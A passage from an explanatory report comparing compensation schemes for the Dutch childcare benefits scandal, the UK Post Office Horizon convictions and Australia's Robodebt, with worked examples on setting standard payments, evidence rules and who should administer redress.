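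The model caused only part of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency, and the officials then often stopped benefits for everyone who used it.

Much of the financial damage came from how the authority and the courts read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove the full payment could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €14,000, the State paid €12,000 of it, and a mother could show receipts for only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full €12,000. Under a proportional reduction, she would have repaid about €430. The highest administrative court abandoned the strict reading in October 2019. An unbiased model might have made her less likely to be checked, but the same rule would have applied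 if she was.

#### The apology and the €30,000 payment

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, and in January 2021 it apologised and resigned.

The Dutch government also apologised to parents individually. Each parent who went through the full assessment had a case handler, who wrote down the parent's account, explained what had happened in each year and apologised on the government's behalf if the parent was a victim. A conversation like this comes much closer to a full apology than a mass email does. In late 2025, parents gave their handlers an average of 8.2 out of 10, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

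Compensation for parents found to be victims includes the benefit they wrongly lost, 25% of that sum for material damage, and €500 for every half-year their problems lasted. If her problems lasted ten years, the mother above would get €12,000, €3,000 and €10,000 respectively. The State would raise the €25,000 total to €30,000.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the State had recognised 43,753 as victims. About 61% of those whose assessment was complete received no more than the €30,000 minimum.

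| Type of payment or relief | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compensation from the initial assessments | About €1.77 billion, or €40,418 per parent on average |
| Public debts cancelled | €1.06 billion |
| Arrears paid off to private creditors | €215.8 million |
| Refunds of private debts that parents had already paid | €5.4 million |
| Penalties paid to applicants for late decisions | €59 million |

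These items come to about €3.1 billion, before payments for further damage, help from municipalities and the cost of running the scheme.

Debt relief is one of the best features of the Dutch scheme. Without it, a parent with €25,000 of arrears might have passed most of her compensation to creditors. In Michigan, by contrast, refunds often went to lawyers while the bankruptcies remained. The Dutch relief does not cover informal debts, such as a loan from a sister, because officials thought these too hard to separate into arrears and principal. The parent can still try to claim the underlying loss, but the sister has to wait to be repaid.

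#### Claims for further damage

The initial payment of €30,000 may be far too little for someone who lost a house or a career, so recognised parents can also claim for further damage. This part of the scheme has been very slow, and only 3,348 parents had received such compensation by the end of 2025. Applications passed 20,000 by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000.

At first, most claims went to the Committee for Actual Damages, which examined each parent's losses individually. At the committee's pace, the remaining claims would have taken another ten to twenty years, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). An advisory committee recommended two simpler routes, both using the same standard amounts for each kind of loss, and the government adopted them (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

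An independent foundation, SGH, runs the compensation route that begins with the parent's own story. The government planned for it to settle 14,000 claims in 2025, but it settled just over 1,300. About two thirds of its settlements up to then, excluding a pilot, exceeded €60,000, so the delay affects people with serious losses. In July 2026, about 7,250 claims were waiting. To clear them by the end of 2027, the government's deadline, SGH would have to settle about 400 a month, nearly four times its 2025 pace.

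The ministry's own route, an online service called MijnHerstel, opened in December 2025. By July 2026 about 2,300 parents had registered and about 75 had signed a settlement. Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation instead, but they have to show how large each loss was and that the benefits affair caused it.

Dutch law lets people claim a penalty when a public body misses a deadline, and frequent missed deadlines account for the €59 million in the table. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Owing more money does not help an agency without enough trained staff decide faster, and processing more than 50,000 formal complaints about lateness also takes up staff time.

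#### Were 20,000 parents paid wrongly?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Those parents would make up almost half of all recognised victims, and at €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

The dispute is about parents whose benefit the authority had stopped, supposedly because they did not answer its letters. When the State could not prove that it had sent those letters, it could treat the parent as a victim of unfair treatment. But mailing records show that standard letters did go out.

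Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the mailing records show only that a letter was sent, not whether or how a parent responded. Assessors also looked at other signs of unfair treatment, such as whether officials had asked for too many documents or stopped a benefit over a trivial irregularity, and many parents qualified for several reasons. Palmen said only repeating every assessment could settle the matter, but she refused to do that because the State had promised parents certainty and a new round would delay the rest.

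Her answer shows that a letter in the records does not make a parent's claim false. The number of mistaken payments could still be large, and it will probably remain unknown because nobody will repeat the assessments. Refusing to reopen the cases still seems right. The parents relied on the State's decision, and demanding €30,000 from people whom the tax authority had once wrongly pursued could repeat the original harm. The ministry now uses the mailing records in appeals and civil cases, and is considering using them for later payments.

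#### Later reforms

The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, but it did not at first legally require them to register. A parent could use the register to discover that a system exists, but would be less likely to learn that a particular input is discriminatory unless the entry lists the inputs and somebody tests their effect.

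The register would not have prevented the all-or-nothing rule, because the rule was an interpretation of the law, not an algorithm. A more direct improvement for parents came in June 2026, when the benefits office began sending new decision letters that show in detail how it calculated a benefit, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the State's publication service. A parent who sees the wrong income in the letter can correct it before a debt builds up.

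### The Post Office Horizon schemes

The British Post Office began using its faulty Horizon accounting software in 1999. It made the people running its branches repay money that had never been missing, and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

Proving each conviction unsafe took years, so in May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of them. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people. Anyone whose conviction was quashed this way can take £600,000 or ask for a full assessment, but must first sign a statement that they did not commit the crime. Anyone who signs falsely could be prosecuted for fraud. The signed statement gives the state some protection against false claims without requiring innocent people to find accounts from 20 years ago.

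People who lost money but were never convicted can usually take £75,000 or ask for a full assessment. By June 2025 the schemes together had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,300 people, an average of about £140,000. A separate scheme now tops up the compensation of the 555 people who exposed the fault in court, because costs had used up most of their 2019 settlement.

The Post Office itself ran the largest scheme, with advice from an independent panel. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found in July 2025 that initial offers had too often been adversarial and that this had lowered settlements. He recommended free legal advice for claimants in that scheme, and the government agreed.

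### Designing redress for thousands of people

| | Robodebt, 2026 settlement | Dutch childcare benefits | Post Office Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sum | A$1,000 or A$1,750 | At least €30,000 | £75,000 or £600,000 |
| For larger losses | Individual assessment instead | A further claim on top | Full assessment instead |
| Main evidence for the standard sum | The government's debt records | The State's files and the parent's account | Eligibility checks, plus a signed statement after a conviction |
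| Who handles claims | The claimants' law firm | A State agency and a foundation | The Post Office and the government |

#### Setting the standard sum

Suppose nine people each lost €10,000 and a tenth lost €150,000, and that assessing each claim costs €5,000. Assessing and compensating everyone would cost €290,000. If the scheme offered €12,000 to anyone who did not want an assessment, the nine would probably accept. The total would fall to €263,000, and nobody would receive less than they had lost.

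A standard sum of €30,000 raises the total to €425,000. The extra €162,000 all goes to the nine people whose losses a €12,000 payment would already have covered. The Dutch government had reasons to be generous, since many losses were hard to document and parents had lost all trust in it. But with a high sum, far more money depends on who is recognised as a victim, so appeals, false claims and political argument become more likely.

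If an early payment is too low, people who need money soon may settle for less than they lost. A Robodebt claimant with A$5,000 in losses can take A$1,750 by early 2027 or wait until about mid-2028 for the full amount. People in debt have the strongest reason to take the smaller payment. An advance on the final award would make waiting easier for them.

The Australian scheme makes people choose between the standard sum and an assessment, which keeps the number of assessments down. Dutch parents can take €30,000 and then claim further damage, so those with serious losses don't have to give up a certain payment to seek a larger one. But this also helped create a queue of more than 20,000 claims for assessors who could handle a few thousand. The Dutch approach is kinder if the State has enough assessors. If it doesn't, it would do better to set standard amounts for common losses from the start,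 which the Netherlands did only later.

#### Believing people or asking for proof

In the Netherlands, the compensation scheme's quick initial check failed to recognise about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, a third of all recognised victims. If NRC is right, the scheme also paid at least 20,000 people wrongly. A stricter test would have reduced the mistaken payments but turned away more real victims.

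The best way to establish who was harmed is often to use the wrongdoer's own records. Australia's government knows from whom it took money under Robodebt, so those people need no evidence to receive the A$1,750. Such records cannot show who became ill or lost a relationship, and one objector to the settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship have no medical file because they could not afford to see a doctor. When the State has lost the records, or its own conduct stopped people from keeping theirs, it should bear most of the risk of mistakes. But it should search its archives before adopting such a rule because, as the Dutch dispute shows, records may later cast doubt on claims it has already paid.

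#### Applying or receiving payment automatically

People did not have to register for the 2021 Robodebt settlement, but they did for the new A$475 million one, and those who did not register get nothing from it. Only about 34% of those who could have registered had done so. Justice Beach thought this rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low, and noted that many of the people affected struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

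Registration makes sense for illness and distress, which the government cannot look up, but much less sense for the A$1,750, because the government's records already show who qualifies. Paying that sum automatically to all 381,000 people who had lost money would have cost up to about A$667 million, more than the A$475 million fund. The choice was therefore between paying everyone a smaller sum and paying more to the third who applied. An automatic payment of A$500 each would have used about A$190 million and left most of the fund for people who could show greater harm.

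#### Who should run the scheme

The organisation that caused the harm has the records and the money, but it has an interest in paying less, and claimants have little reason to trust it. The Post Office scheme had both problems. The Dutch agency has shown more goodwill, but parents have filed almost 20,000 objections to its decisions under the various schemes. Of the objections it had formally decided by the end of 2025, it upheld 37% wholly or partly.

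Justice Beach appointed the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, to run the Robodebt scheme. The government had wanted to let other firms compete for the work, and the independent lawyers advising the court narrowly agreed. He refused because competition would cause delay and Gordon Legal knew the claimants, many of whom are vulnerable. He worried that an accounting firm might rely on "algorithmic procedures".

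His concern about compassion is reasonable, but so is the concern about cost. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 per registered person, which is more than a quarter of a payment of A$1,750. The government pays this on top of compensation, an independent assessor reviews the bills, and Gordon Legal must report its costs every quarter. The same arrangement would suit other mass schemes, with the wrongdoer supplying the records and money, someone the claimants trust deciding the claims, and an outsider checking the spending.
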